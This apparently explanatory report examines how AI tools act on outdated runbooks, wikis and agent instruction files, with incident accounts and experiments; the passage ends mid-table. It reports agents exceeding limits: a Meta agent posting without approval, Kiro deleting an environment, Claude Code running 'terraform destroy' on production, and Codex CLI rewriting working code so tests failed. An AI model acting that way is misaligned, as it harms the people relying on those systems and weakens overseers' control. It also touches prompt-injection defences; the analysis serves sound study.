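# AI tools acting on outdated internal documentation: misconfiguration, excessive permissions and infrastructure change

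## What does it mean for an AI tool to act on outdated internal documentation?

Internal documentation is an organisation's written guidance on its computer systems, such as wiki pages, policies, repair procedures and files of instructions for software tools. In IT Brew's *As IT integrates AI into workflows, documentation is more critical than ever* (2026), Kevin Sequeira of the software company Kaseya compares it to an operating manual that records what the systems are and how staff configure, connect, secure and back them up. A document is outdated, or stale, if it was correct when written but a later change to the system made it wrong. Engineers have long worked around such pages. Language models now read them too, and either use them to advise engineers or change the systems directly.

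### The documents

A runbook, which some companies call a "troubleshooting guide", is a written procedure for operating a system or repairing a known fault. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 92 of these guides from nine teams at Microsoft. A typical step has a title, a description with the commands or queries to run, the expected result, and a rule for choosing the next step. Most guides had between 5 and 15 steps, and on average more than a third of the text consisted of query templates for an engineer to fill in and run. A runbook is therefore close to a program written in prose. It names particular tables, servers, ports and accounts, and a later change to any of them can make the text wrong. *FixItFlow* (2026), a paper on generating such guides automatically, lists outdated commands among the reasons their quality varies.

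An agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to run commands or edit configuration. Coding agents read an instruction file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of every session. Developers write this file. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, suggests filling it with build commands, conventions and project layout, and reviewing it periodically to remove outdated instructions. Even busy projects leave some outdated instructions in place. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found that the software company Supabase had moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, but for 13 days a file for agents still described version 18. In the repository of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, someone deleted a document, but for 24 days the instruction file still included an instruction to keep it up to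 date.

### How the text reaches the model

Vendors train general-purpose models on public data. A model therefore does not initially know a company's naming conventions, service layout or runbooks, as TechTarget's *How to use AI agents for infrastructure management* points out, and the company has to supply them. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found that access to internal data strengthens the positive effect of AI tools on individual effectiveness and code quality. Its guidance also warns against connecting a tool to incorrect information.

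For large document collections, AI tools usually rely on retrieval, which finds passages in a document store and places them in the model's input before it answers. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the steps. Software extracts the text, cuts it into passages, and uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The same embedding model turns each question into a vector. The system then inserts the passages with the most similar vectors into the prompt, and the language model writes an answer from them. In this basic form, the language model does not choose the passages. Similarity depends on subject and wording, so a four-year-old page about a database can score as high as one written last week.

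*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent that worked on support tickets for a data-reporting service over 17 weeks and 232 incidents. D'Antonio and Xie, both at Amazon Web Services, instructed the agent to search the runbooks first, and each search passed the five best passages to the model. The agent could query logs and other tools only after that. They recommend treating the runbooks as "decision making logic for the agent" and reviewing them as strictly as business code. They also concede that advice in the runbooks may go stale as systems change, and that they built nothing to detect it.

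An index is also a copy, so it can be out of date even when the original document is current. Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, accepts uploaded runbooks, internal wiki addresses and code repositories. According to Microsoft, a timestamp shows when the system processed each source, so an administrator can confirm that the index contains the latest version of a runbook. The timestamp does not show whether that version is still accurate.

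Agent software loads instruction files whole, without a search step. The notes that Claude Code writes for itself from a developer's corrections also load without a search, at the start of each session. Operations agents also save notes, and a Microsoft tutorial shows how to have the agent turn one of its own investigations into a runbook and store it for later conversations.

### What a change to infrastructure consists of

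A language model only produces text. When it "uses a tool", it writes a call with parameters, and the surrounding program executes that call with its own credentials. What the call can do therefore depends on that program and its credentials.

Many organisations manage servers, networks and permissions through infrastructure as code. Engineers declare in files what should exist, and a tool such as Terraform creates or changes the real resources to match. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle as declaring a state, comparing it with the current environment, and applying the difference. Configuration drift occurs when the running configuration diverges from the declared one, for example because someone opens a port by hand during an emergency and never records it in the files.

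Terraform keeps a state file that records the resources it manages and which real server a line in the configuration file refers to. Before any operation, it refreshes this record against the real infrastructure, according to HashiCorp's *State*, a page of the Terraform manual. If a resource is in the state file but no longer in the configuration, Terraform plans to destroy it. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* adds that users with large infrastructures often turn off the refresh because querying every resource takes too long, and Terraform then treats the cached record as accurate.

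Stale documentation is a different fault from drift. Every server can match its declared configuration while the company's wiki still describes the servers as they were three years ago. Terraform can compare a configuration with a live system because software can read both, but no comparable check runs by default between prose documentation and the system it describes.

Changes commonly reach running systems through a CI/CD pipeline, which automatically tests and releases them. An engineer or an agent submits a change as a pull request, a proposal that others can review. Once someone merges it, the pipeline deploys it. Some reviewers are now agents too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers one that can analyse every pull request and check, before deployment, that access policies allow the change to work.

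Those policies are attached to roles. AWS defines a role as an entity with specific permissions that people, applications or services can take on. While they hold it, they have only those permissions. An engineer can also assign a role to a computing job, whose programs then use the role's credentials automatically, according to AWS's *WKLD.01 Use IAM roles for compute environment permissions*. Administrators can change a role's permissions without changing its name.

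### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A company runs a payments job, a program that reads and writes payment records in a database. An old runbook for repairing the job contains two instructions:

- open database port 5432 to the network 10.0.0.0/8;
- attach the role "ops-admin" to the payments job.

PostgreSQL, a common database, accepts connections on port 5432 by default. The notation 10.0.0.0/8 covers the roughly 16.8 million addresses that begin with 10, which are reserved for private networks.

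After an engineer wrote the runbook, contractors joined that network and the role "ops-admin" gained administrator rights. Nobody has edited the runbook, and the port, network and role still have the same names.

### From document to harm

An outdated page does no damage by itself. Harm needs a chain of five steps:

1. **The system changes.** An administrator admits new people to a network, say, or edits a role.
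2. **The document does not.** Nobody updates the page, or somebody does and the index keeps the old copy.
3. **The tool draws a conclusion.** The old passage enters the model's input, and the answer depends on it. The outdated belief on which the proposed action rests is the stale premise.
4. **A person or the tool acts on it.** Someone runs the command or merges the change, or the agent does.
5. **The change takes effect.** The pipeline, Terraform or a cloud console applies it to running systems.

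Months can pass between the second step and the third with nothing visibly wrong. In the invented example, the first two steps have already happened, and the third will not happen until somebody asks how to repair the payments job.

An agent that reads an outdated page may still make a mistake for another reason. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for whether a record accounts for a failure. The test was devised for the records that coding agents store between tasks, but it fits a runbook just as well. Let $\hat{r}$ be the record that the agent retrieved and $r^*$ the same record corrected to be valid today. With the rest of the agent's input held fixed, let $\hat{a}$ and $a^*$ be the actions that the agent proposes from each. The record accounts for the failure if it is wrong or does not apply to the present task, if $\hat{a} \neq a^*$, and if $\hat{a}$ misses the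 goal or breaks a safety rule. A model's output varies from run to run, so one comparison is weak evidence.

The condition $\hat{a} \neq a^*$ is the one that accounts of real incidents can seldom establish. Suppose a tool would propose "ops-admin" even with a corrected runbook in its input, because it can find no other role. Then the stale runbook did not cause the excessive access.

### Advice and action

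The fourth step can take two routes. On the advice route, the tool answers and an engineer makes the change, as happened in an incident at Amazon's retail business that involved an outdated wiki. D'Antonio and Xie's agent also worked this way. It posted its assessment as a comment on the ticket, typically within 36 seconds, and the on-call engineers decided what to do. Its instructions required it to cite sources for its findings, with a link to the runbook where one applied, so an engineer could read the page.

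On the action route, the AI tool issues the command itself. Weber finds that vendors' labels roughly match this difference, with "copilot" used for tools that perform single steps the user confirms and "agent" for tools that plan and execute many steps and show the user only the outcome.

Some AI tools act only after a person approves, and one product can offer several settings. In Review mode, Azure SRE Agent proposes an infrastructure operation and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it executes the operation immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. Review is also the agent-wide default, but incident response plans default to Autonomous. The manual's sample approval request lists the fault, the proposed restart and the likely downtime. It doesn't mention any document the proposal is based on, so someone approving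 a similar request would not know which page to check.

The agent's run mode determines whether it asks for approval before acting, and its permissions separately determine whether it can reach the resource. If it lacks a permission, it requests temporary access on a user's behalf.

### Errors that look the same from outside

A wrong command looks the same whatever produced it, so sorting these errors means tracing where the false statement came from.

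A fabricated answer, or hallucination, has no source. D'Antonio and Xie report a borderline case in which their agent over-generalised from another service's runbook and suggested adding a check of a log file that did not exist in that setting. A reviewer rejected the suggestion. The runbook may have been accurate for its own service, and correcting it would not have helped.

Outdated training knowledge resembles outdated documentation in that it may once have been true, but it is stored in the model rather than in the company's files. A model might recommend a command that the vendor has since withdrawn, even though no page in the wiki mentions that command.

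Companies use retrieval to give the model passages to answer from, which reduces fabrication and supplies facts missing from its training data. But retrieval can also put a stale runbook into the prompt. The usual remedy of showing the source works less well in that case, because an engineer who checks the answer against the outdated page will find that they agree.

Prompt injection is a security problem in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an agent will carry them out. Defences are based on where text comes from. Developers train models to give tool output lower priority than user instructions, and other methods trace untrusted input through the system.

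A stale document passes such checks because a trusted colleague wrote it, nobody has tampered with it, and it is stored in the right place. In an example from Peng and colleagues, an agent has recorded that a branch of a code repository is unprotected. The branch has since become protected, but the agent relies on its record and proposes a forced overwrite that the rules now prohibit. The record is authentic, and no attacker is involved. Similarly, the edit history of the runbook for the payments job would show who wrote it and that nobody has altered it since, but would contain nothing about the contractors or the new rights of "ops-admin".

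## What has gone wrong in practice?

Four incidents between December 2025 and March 2026 involved AI tools that advised on live systems or changed them directly. Press accounts often group them together, but the organisation involved blames an outdated document in only one.

| Incident | What the tool read | Who made the change | What allowed it | What broke | Outdated source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
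| Amazon's retail site, March 2026 | An internal wiki | An engineer | Unknown; Amazon says its systems let the error spread too far | Probably delivery times and some orders | Yes, according to Amazon |
| Meta, March 2026 | A question on an internal forum; other sources unknown | An employee | Unknown | Limits on access to company and user data, for about two hours | No evidence of one |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Unknown | The Kiro agent, according to press sources | A role with broader permissions than expected | A cost-tracking service in one region, for 13 hours | No evidence of one |
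| Alexey Grigorev's course platform, February 2026 | An older Terraform state file | The Claude Code agent | Access to production, with no deletion protection | Database, network and servers, for about a day | An older file, but accurate about production |

### Amazon's retail site, March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times count of four high-severity incidents at Amazon's online shop in the first week of March. During one of them, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon's retail technology group discussed the outages at its weekly meeting on 10 March, and the Financial Times reported that an internal briefing for the meeting listed AI-assisted changes as a factor.

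Amazon replied in a public statement that only one of the outages involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". That sentence is nearly all the public evidence for the best-known case involving an outdated document. Amazon does not describe the page, the advice, the change or the engineer's permissions.

The word "inferred" also leaves open whether the wiki page contained the bad instruction or the tool drew a conclusion that the page didn't support. Amazon does not mention trying the test from Peng and colleagues, which would involve giving the tool a corrected page and seeing whether its advice changed.

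An engineer made the change on advice from an AI tool, and nothing in Amazon's account suggests that the tool ran a command itself. Some coverage makes this less clear. Fortune's headline for Roytburg's article attributes the website's crash to advice "that an AI agent took from an old wiki", and the article quotes Amazon's statement with the words "an agent" where Amazon's page has "an AI tool".

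In the same statement, Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon is in effect treating the weak limits as the cause and the bad advice as background. But "unrelated" is too strong, because by Amazon's own account the outage depended on both. Without the advice, the engineer would presumably not have made that change, and with tighter limits the change would have done less damage. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, ridiculed the company's insistence that the AI tool had not written any of the code.

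#### The dispute with the Financial Times

The briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" since the third quarter of 2025, and named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. The Financial Times, which saw both versions, reported that the reference to GenAI was deleted before the meeting. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quoted another contributing factor: new uses of generative AI for which best practices and safeguards were "not yet fully established".

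Amazon denies that AI-written code caused several outages, and says that the Financial Times corrected some of its first assertions. This denial conflicts with the briefing less than it seems to, because the briefing covered a pattern over several months and the denial concerns a few outages in one week. An "AI-assisted change" can also be one that an engineer made by hand on an AI tool's advice, which is how Amazon describes the wiki case. Neither phrase in the briefing refers to outdated documentation.

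The two sides also disagree about whether Amazon introduced a new approval rule. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's technology, reportedly wrote to staff that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Tom's Hardware reported this as a rule already in force. Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement exists (*Proceed with caution*, 2026).

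Business Insider, also citing internal documents, reported a broader change: according to a summary by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect customers, requiring engineers to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. This rule would apply whether or not an engineer had used AI, so if the report is right, Amazon could truthfully deny new approval requirements for engineers "working with AI tools" while tightening approval for everybody.

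#### Which outage was it?

Nobody has publicly established which of the outages involved the wiki. Amazon does not say, and PC Gamer noted that outsiders did not know which incidents the meeting had discussed.

The best clue comes from reports of Amazon's internal review. The Indian Express's *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* describes two outages. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders and recorded roughly 1.6 million website errors. The review reportedly named Q, Amazon's AI assistant, as one of the main contributors. On 5 March orders in the United States fell by 99 per cent, a loss of 6.3 million orders. The reported factor in that outage was a change that somebody had deployed without approval to production, the live systems that customers use.

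It is reasonable to infer, though unconfirmed, that the wiki case was the outage of 2 March. According to leaked Amazon documents, Q contributed to that outage, and Amazon has said publicly that only one of the week's outages involved AI. If the inference is right, the outdated wiki had no part in the six-hour failure that Fortune's headline brings to mind, which lost about fifty times as many orders.

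The Indian Express has probably combined the events of 2 March and 5 March. It lists both the nearly six-hour duration and the failures of checkout, prices and account pages under 2 March. Hollywood Life's *Amazon Outages March 2026* (2026) dates the outage to 5 March, from about 2 p.m. to about 8 p.m. Eastern time, which agrees with Roytburg's "last Thursday".

### Meta, March 2026

At Meta, too, a person acted on an AI tool's bad advice, but nobody has traced the advice to a document. The Information, which broke the story, saw internal messages and an incident report. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

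The AI Incident Database's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge, reports that an employee then followed the advice, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta classed the event as "SEV1", the second-highest severity on its scale. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that "no user data was mishandled", and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

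Two permissions mattered here. The agent could post publicly without asking, and the employee could make a change that opened sensitive data to colleagues. The agent acted without approval, as headlines reported, but the unapproved act was a forum post. Clayton stressed that it "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". No account identifies the setting that the employee changed, and accounts differ on who that employee was. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says the person who asked the question acted on the answer, while The Decoder says "a second employee" did.

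The Verge, ITPro and The Decoder all drew on The Information's report. They say the advice was inaccurate, but none of them mentions an outdated source. The advice may have come from a stale runbook, old training data or a page about a different system, or it may have had no source. It is impossible to tell which without the agent's log, so the incident is evidence about AI errors in general but cannot count as a case of outdated documentation.

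It does show that an AI tool needs little access to contribute to a security failure. Nik Kairinos, head of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access, only "a human to trust its output". Similarly, in the invented payments job, an assistant that can only answer questions could still recommend the role "ops-admin", and an engineer with the right to attach it would then do so.

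### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In the Cost Explorer incident, unlike the first two, an agent apparently made the change itself. Cost Explorer shows AWS customers what they are spending. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. The newspaper's four sources said, according to GeekWire, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable".

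In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

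Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. It explains why the deletion was possible, whereas the Financial Times explained why it happened, so the two accounts can both be true. A spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it may take, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. If so, someone either approved the deletion or had turned off the authorisation request, and the senior employee's remark suggests the latter. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

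Neither side mentions a wiki, a runbook or any other document, so the incident is evidence about a role that was too broad to begin with. The role may have been "broader than expected" because someone relied on an old description of it, much as the runbook for the payments job refers to "ops-admin" as it was before that role gained administrator rights. That is speculation, and no published account supports it.

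Amazon called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. Amazon was therefore disputing which division the event had affected, not whether it had happened.

### Alexey Grigorev's production database, February 2026

The best-documented incident happened to an individual, Alexey Grigorev. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering, and he described the loss of its database in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, on his newsletter alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code to help move a different website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he added the new one to the Terraform set-up that already managed the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

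The rest took about an hour on the evening of 26 February:

1. **The state file was missing.** Grigorev had recently changed computers, and Terraform's record of the existing resources was still on the old one.
2. **Terraform created duplicates.** He let the agent run "terraform plan" and "terraform apply". With no record of anything existing, Terraform started to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, asked about it and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some of them.
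3. **The agent began to clean up.** He told it to use AWS's command-line tool to work out which resources were new and to delete only those.
4. **An older state file arrived.** Meanwhile he copied an archive of his Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it, for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the older one. Grigorev did not notice.
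5. **The agent switched methods.** It reported that it could not finish the clean-up one resource at a time and would run "terraform destroy" instead, on the grounds that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let it proceed.
6. **Terraform destroyed production.** The command removes everything that the state file lists. The older file listed the course platform, so Terraform deleted its database, network, servers and load balancers.

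The automated backups were also deleted. Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10 per cent to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy of the database that did not appear in his console. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including a table with 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

The disaster came from a false belief about what the file covered. Although an older file had replaced a newer one, the older file described production correctly. It did not list the duplicates, which were all that Grigorev wanted to delete. "Terraform destroy" would have been a sensible command if the file had listed only the duplicates, but this file listed the live platform, so the command was ruinous.

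The usual protections against stale records would not have helped, because refreshing the state file would only have confirmed that the database existed and that the file described it. By the test from Peng and colleagues, the older file does not account for the failure, even though it did not apply to the task, because the agent would probably have issued the same command with the right file. The outcome depended on which file Terraform read when it ran the command.

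In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) traces the root cause to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. That explains the duplicates, but the deletion came from the second mistake, the overwritten file. Grigorev blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. The agent could reach production and run destructive commands, and he had not switched on deletion protection for the database. He has since switched it on and moved the state file from a laptop to shared storage, and he now runs every Terraform command himself.

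### Could a human have made the same mistakes?

Amazon and Meta gave their critics similar answers. Amazon said the Cost Explorer fault could have occurred with any tool or by hand. Meta's Clayton said the agent had only posted inaccurate advice, which a human could also have done.

This is correct but incomplete. Anyone with the misconfigured role at AWS could have deleted the environment. Engineers followed outdated wiki pages long before language models existed, and colleagues regularly give each other wrong answers on forums. Removing the AI tool would have left the broad role and the outdated wiki page in place.

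However, the reply shows only that a person could have made the same error, not that a person was as likely to make it. The Verge's reporter responded to Clayton that a person might have tested further and used more judgement before posting. A person may also be more likely to notice that a page on the wiki is outdated. An engineer who opens an old page can see when it was last edited and may recognise the name of a retired system, but an AI tool's answer based on that page may include neither clue. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures to support this, and it sells such tools.

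Only Grigorev's account is detailed enough to show how human review made a difference. He stopped the first bad command because he saw the list of resources that Terraform was creating. He does not mention seeing any list before "terraform destroy", which ran with automatic approval. In his view, delegating these commands "removed the last safety layer". Yet he also made several of the errors himself, and the agent's initial advice was better than his decision.

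The argument matters less for choosing repairs than for estimating how much risk AI tools add. Correcting the wiki and narrowing the role's permissions would help whether a person or an AI tool acts next. Estimating the added risk would require a comparison in which people and tools work from the same outdated page, and none of the four incidents includes one.

### How far incident reports can be trusted

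Researchers often use public databases to count such events, but the entries for these cases are less reliable than the articles behind them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an AI incident monitor whose summaries it labels as AI-generated. According to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), poorly reviewed AI-generated code caused severe outages in both the online store and AWS. Amazon denies both parts of this account. The entry is dated 10 March, the day of the Amazon meeting, and its summary does not mention the wiki. Anyone using these summaries to count cases of outdated documentation would miss the Amazon incident, the only one of the four in which a company has admitted that outdated documentation was involved.

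The summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) attributes the data exposure to a rogue agent that gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval. It does not mention the employee who made the change. The AI Incident Database (2026) entry for the same case cites a single press report and dates the incident to 18 March, although that report places it in the previous week.

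The press coverage also mixes different kinds of failure. The Decoder follows its account of the Meta incident with two more examples: an agent that deleted a Meta employee's emails against her instructions, and the Cost Explorer outage. Listing them together makes them look like a trend, although the first was a failure to follow instructions and the second involved excessive permissions.

Even with perfect records, these four cases could not show how often outdated documentation leads to harm. Calculating a rate would also require the number of changes engineers made on an AI tool's advice during the same months, which nobody has published. The share of these cases that involved outdated documentation, one in four, cannot be generalized either, because the four became public for reasons unrelated to documentation. Employees talked to reporters or leaked papers about three of them, and Grigorev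 chose to write about the fourth.

The selection of reported cases could make the problem look more or less common than it is. Reporters in early 2026 wanted stories about AI tools breaking things, and an outage caused by an engineer who had read the same outdated page without AI would hardly have made the news. On the other hand, most organisations never publish their incident reviews, and an investigator who finds a wrong command may never trace it to a page written years earlier. Mistakes caught in time leave even less of a public record. David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked valid but depended on false assumptions about the company's own systems, and would have taken down the production database if deployed. He did not say where the assumptions had come from.

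## Why do AI tools follow an outdated document when the live system contradicts it?

Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the problem arises in two stages. First, search software selects a page because it covers the right subject, whether or not it is still accurate. Then, even if the agent also reads the current code and finds a contradiction, it usually follows the page's instructions. This evidence comes from experiments because incident reports seldom include the full text of a model's input, which is needed to explain why it relied on an old page.

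### Search finds the right subject, not the current facts

The usual measure of similarity in retrieval, according to *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a paper on searching very large collections, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the vector of the question and $d$ is the vector of the passage, both computed from text alone. In the invented payments example, the runbook's text stayed the same when "ops-admin" gained administrator rights, so $d$ did too, and the runbook still scores as high as it did when it was correct. The role's live permissions are not among the candidates because the index holds only documents.

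Storing a corrected version next to the old one helps less than one might hope, since two versions of a policy share most of their words. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, had a language model write families of Korean policy documents in which each amendment changed a few clauses and kept the rest. On the legal and university documents, four standard retrievers put a correct version among the first ten results for only about 27 to 32 per cent of questions. The researchers then added dates to the score:

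$$\text{Score}=(1-\alpha)\,S+\alpha\,T$$

$S$ is the similarity of the text. $T$ increases as the time of the question gets closer to the period when the clause was valid, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to dates. This raised the share to between 28 and 34 per cent. The method also needs dates to work out when a clause applied. Formal policies often contain them, but a runbook stops being valid when somebody edits a role or a network, probably without thinking of the runbook.

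Many systems add a re-ranker, a model that reorders the search results before the language model reads them. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on 7,316 questions about changing facts, such as who coaches a football team. Each question came with one correct passage and fifty wrong ones, each marked with its date. Of the wrong passages that the re-rankers placed above the correct one, 84 to 98 per cent were outdated. That may partly reflect the mix of wrong passages, since a pool made up mostly of outdated ones would produce mostly that kind of error. A more telling result is that the strongest re-ranker scored 58.5 out of 100 when a question merely used the present tense, compared with 66.3 when it included words such as "most recent". An engineer who asks how to repair the payments job is unlikely to include such words.

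Even after a successful search, the model still has to choose between pages that disagree. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors of two leading models and found that most arose after the search, often with the necessary evidence already in the input. But adding outdated pages did only modest damage, lowering GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 70.8 per cent with the correct pages alone to 64.6 per cent. The models seem to cope with outdated pages largely by looking at dates, since swapping the timestamps of old and correct pages, with the content unchanged, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Relying on dates is risky on a wiki, where correcting a typo can give a five-year-old page today's date and there is often no newer page to compare it with.

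### Instructions outrank what the agent reads

A coding agent that has loaded an instruction file can also open the code that the file describes. When the two disagree, the agent may still follow the file, because developers train models to rank their inputs in an order that favors the file over the code.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, set out the order that OpenAI uses: system messages come first, then developer messages, then user messages, and the output of tools comes last. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the responses that the instructions at rank $i$ allow, counting from the top. Then

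$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1}\cap C_i\neq\emptyset\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model should ignore any instruction that conflicts with anything ranked above it. OpenAI (2025) states the same principle in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Much of the principle's purpose is to defend against prompt injection.

Xu and Wu argue that this defence has a side effect. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message, after an introduction stating that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that the model must follow them exactly. Codex CLI also puts AGENTS.md in a user message. The existing code reaches the model only when the agent opens a file, so it arrives as tool output.

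Suppose CLAUDE.md contains the line "Use print() for progress messages", but every module now uses logging, a more configurable way of recording what a program does. The developer was describing the code as it was then, but worded the description as a command, and the command remained after the code changed. The tool treats it as an instruction from the user and gives the logging calls the lowest priority. A new progress message can't match both, so the tool uses print().

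*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) placed conflicting rules in different parts of an agent's input. Across nine model versions, rules in system prompts, project files and user requests tended to prevail over rules in tool and skill descriptions. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because a tool's description is not its output.

### What agents did when the file and the code disagreed

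Xu and Wu tested the idea on 40 small Python projects. Each had three to eight modules that passed all their tests, an instruction file, and a request for a new feature. The code consistently used one set of conventions and the file prescribed another. There were 16 kinds of convention, for things such as progress messages and amounts of money, and each kind appeared in both directions. For example, in some projects the file prescribed print and the code used logging, and in others the reverse, so a model's general preference for logging could not explain the result.

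The feature requests did not mention conventions, but each required choosing between conventions four or five times. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each built every feature twice with the ordinary set-up and twice with one extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, for a total of 320 runs.

In the ordinary set-up, 649 of 720 choices (90.1 per cent) followed the outdated file, 4.2 per cent followed the code, and the rest matched neither.

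Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of its 80 runs, yet 86.2 per cent of its choices in those 79 runs followed the outdated file. In one reply it listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault.

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 replies and followed the file in 93.9 per cent of its choices. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. Xu and Wu then restored each project's original tests, and 17 of those 20 runs failed them. In one project the agent had replaced a defined set of values with plain text constants, so the original tests could no longer import the set.

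In the extra sentence, Xu and Wu told the agents to follow the existing code wherever it contradicts the documentation, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs, neither rewrote existing code, and the share of runs that passed their tests rose from 89.4 to 100 per cent. The user needs to add the sentence only once, and nobody has to find the outdated line first.

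### Is the ranking really the cause?

Xu and Wu take this reversal as support for their explanation, because the outdated file and its place in the input were the same in both conditions. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since a clear tie-breaker would probably have worked under other explanations too. For example, models may simply prefer explicit statements to implicit examples, regardless of source. "Use print()" is a clear instruction, whereas a module full of logging calls only shows what somebody did before.

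An earlier experiment gives some reason to suspect this. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) wrote ten engineering rules into a file named STYLE.md and made the existing code contradict either four or all ten of them. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the written rules on every contested decision. Agent software does not load STYLE.md automatically, and the tasks apparently told the agents to read it. If so, the agents followed the file even though its text arrived as tool output, with the same rank as the code.

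Being told to read the file may have led the tool to give it the authority of an instruction. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the cause was the file's authority, its written form or the order in which the tool read its sources. Testing this would require supplying the same outdated line as an instruction in some runs and as tool output in others, which neither study did.

Their experiment also shows what a bad standard costs. In some trials the standard required the worse practice and the code demonstrated the better one. The agents then calculated money with floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, although the existing code used whole cents. A further comparison covered 3,385 decisions:

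- with a standard that agreed with the good code, agents chose the better form every time;
- with no standard, they chose it 33 per cent of the time;
- with a standard that required the worse form, they never chose it.

A misleading standard was therefore worse than none. The middle figure also shows that good code is a weak guide when nobody has told the agent to follow it.

Newer models may be somewhat less likely to follow documentation. In Xu and Wu's later study, Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration, but in most choices of the other 14 kinds.

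### Three outdated lines from real projects

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, worked with outdated lines that they had found in active projects, and reached a milder result. Each line had been correct until a folder or file moved:

- **pyflow**, a tool for analysing Python programs, had a test command that named a folder whose tests moved elsewhere on 14 July 2026.
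- **aghub**, written in the language Rust, had a procedure for adding a component that placed new code in a folder no longer in use.
- **cog**, which packages machine-learning models, had a line giving the old location of a source file.

Claude Code had to fix 22 bugs, most of which the researchers had planted. It worked with the line outdated, corrected or deleted, using two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. With repeats, this came to 732 runs. The number that used the old path varied widely:

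| Line | Left outdated | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
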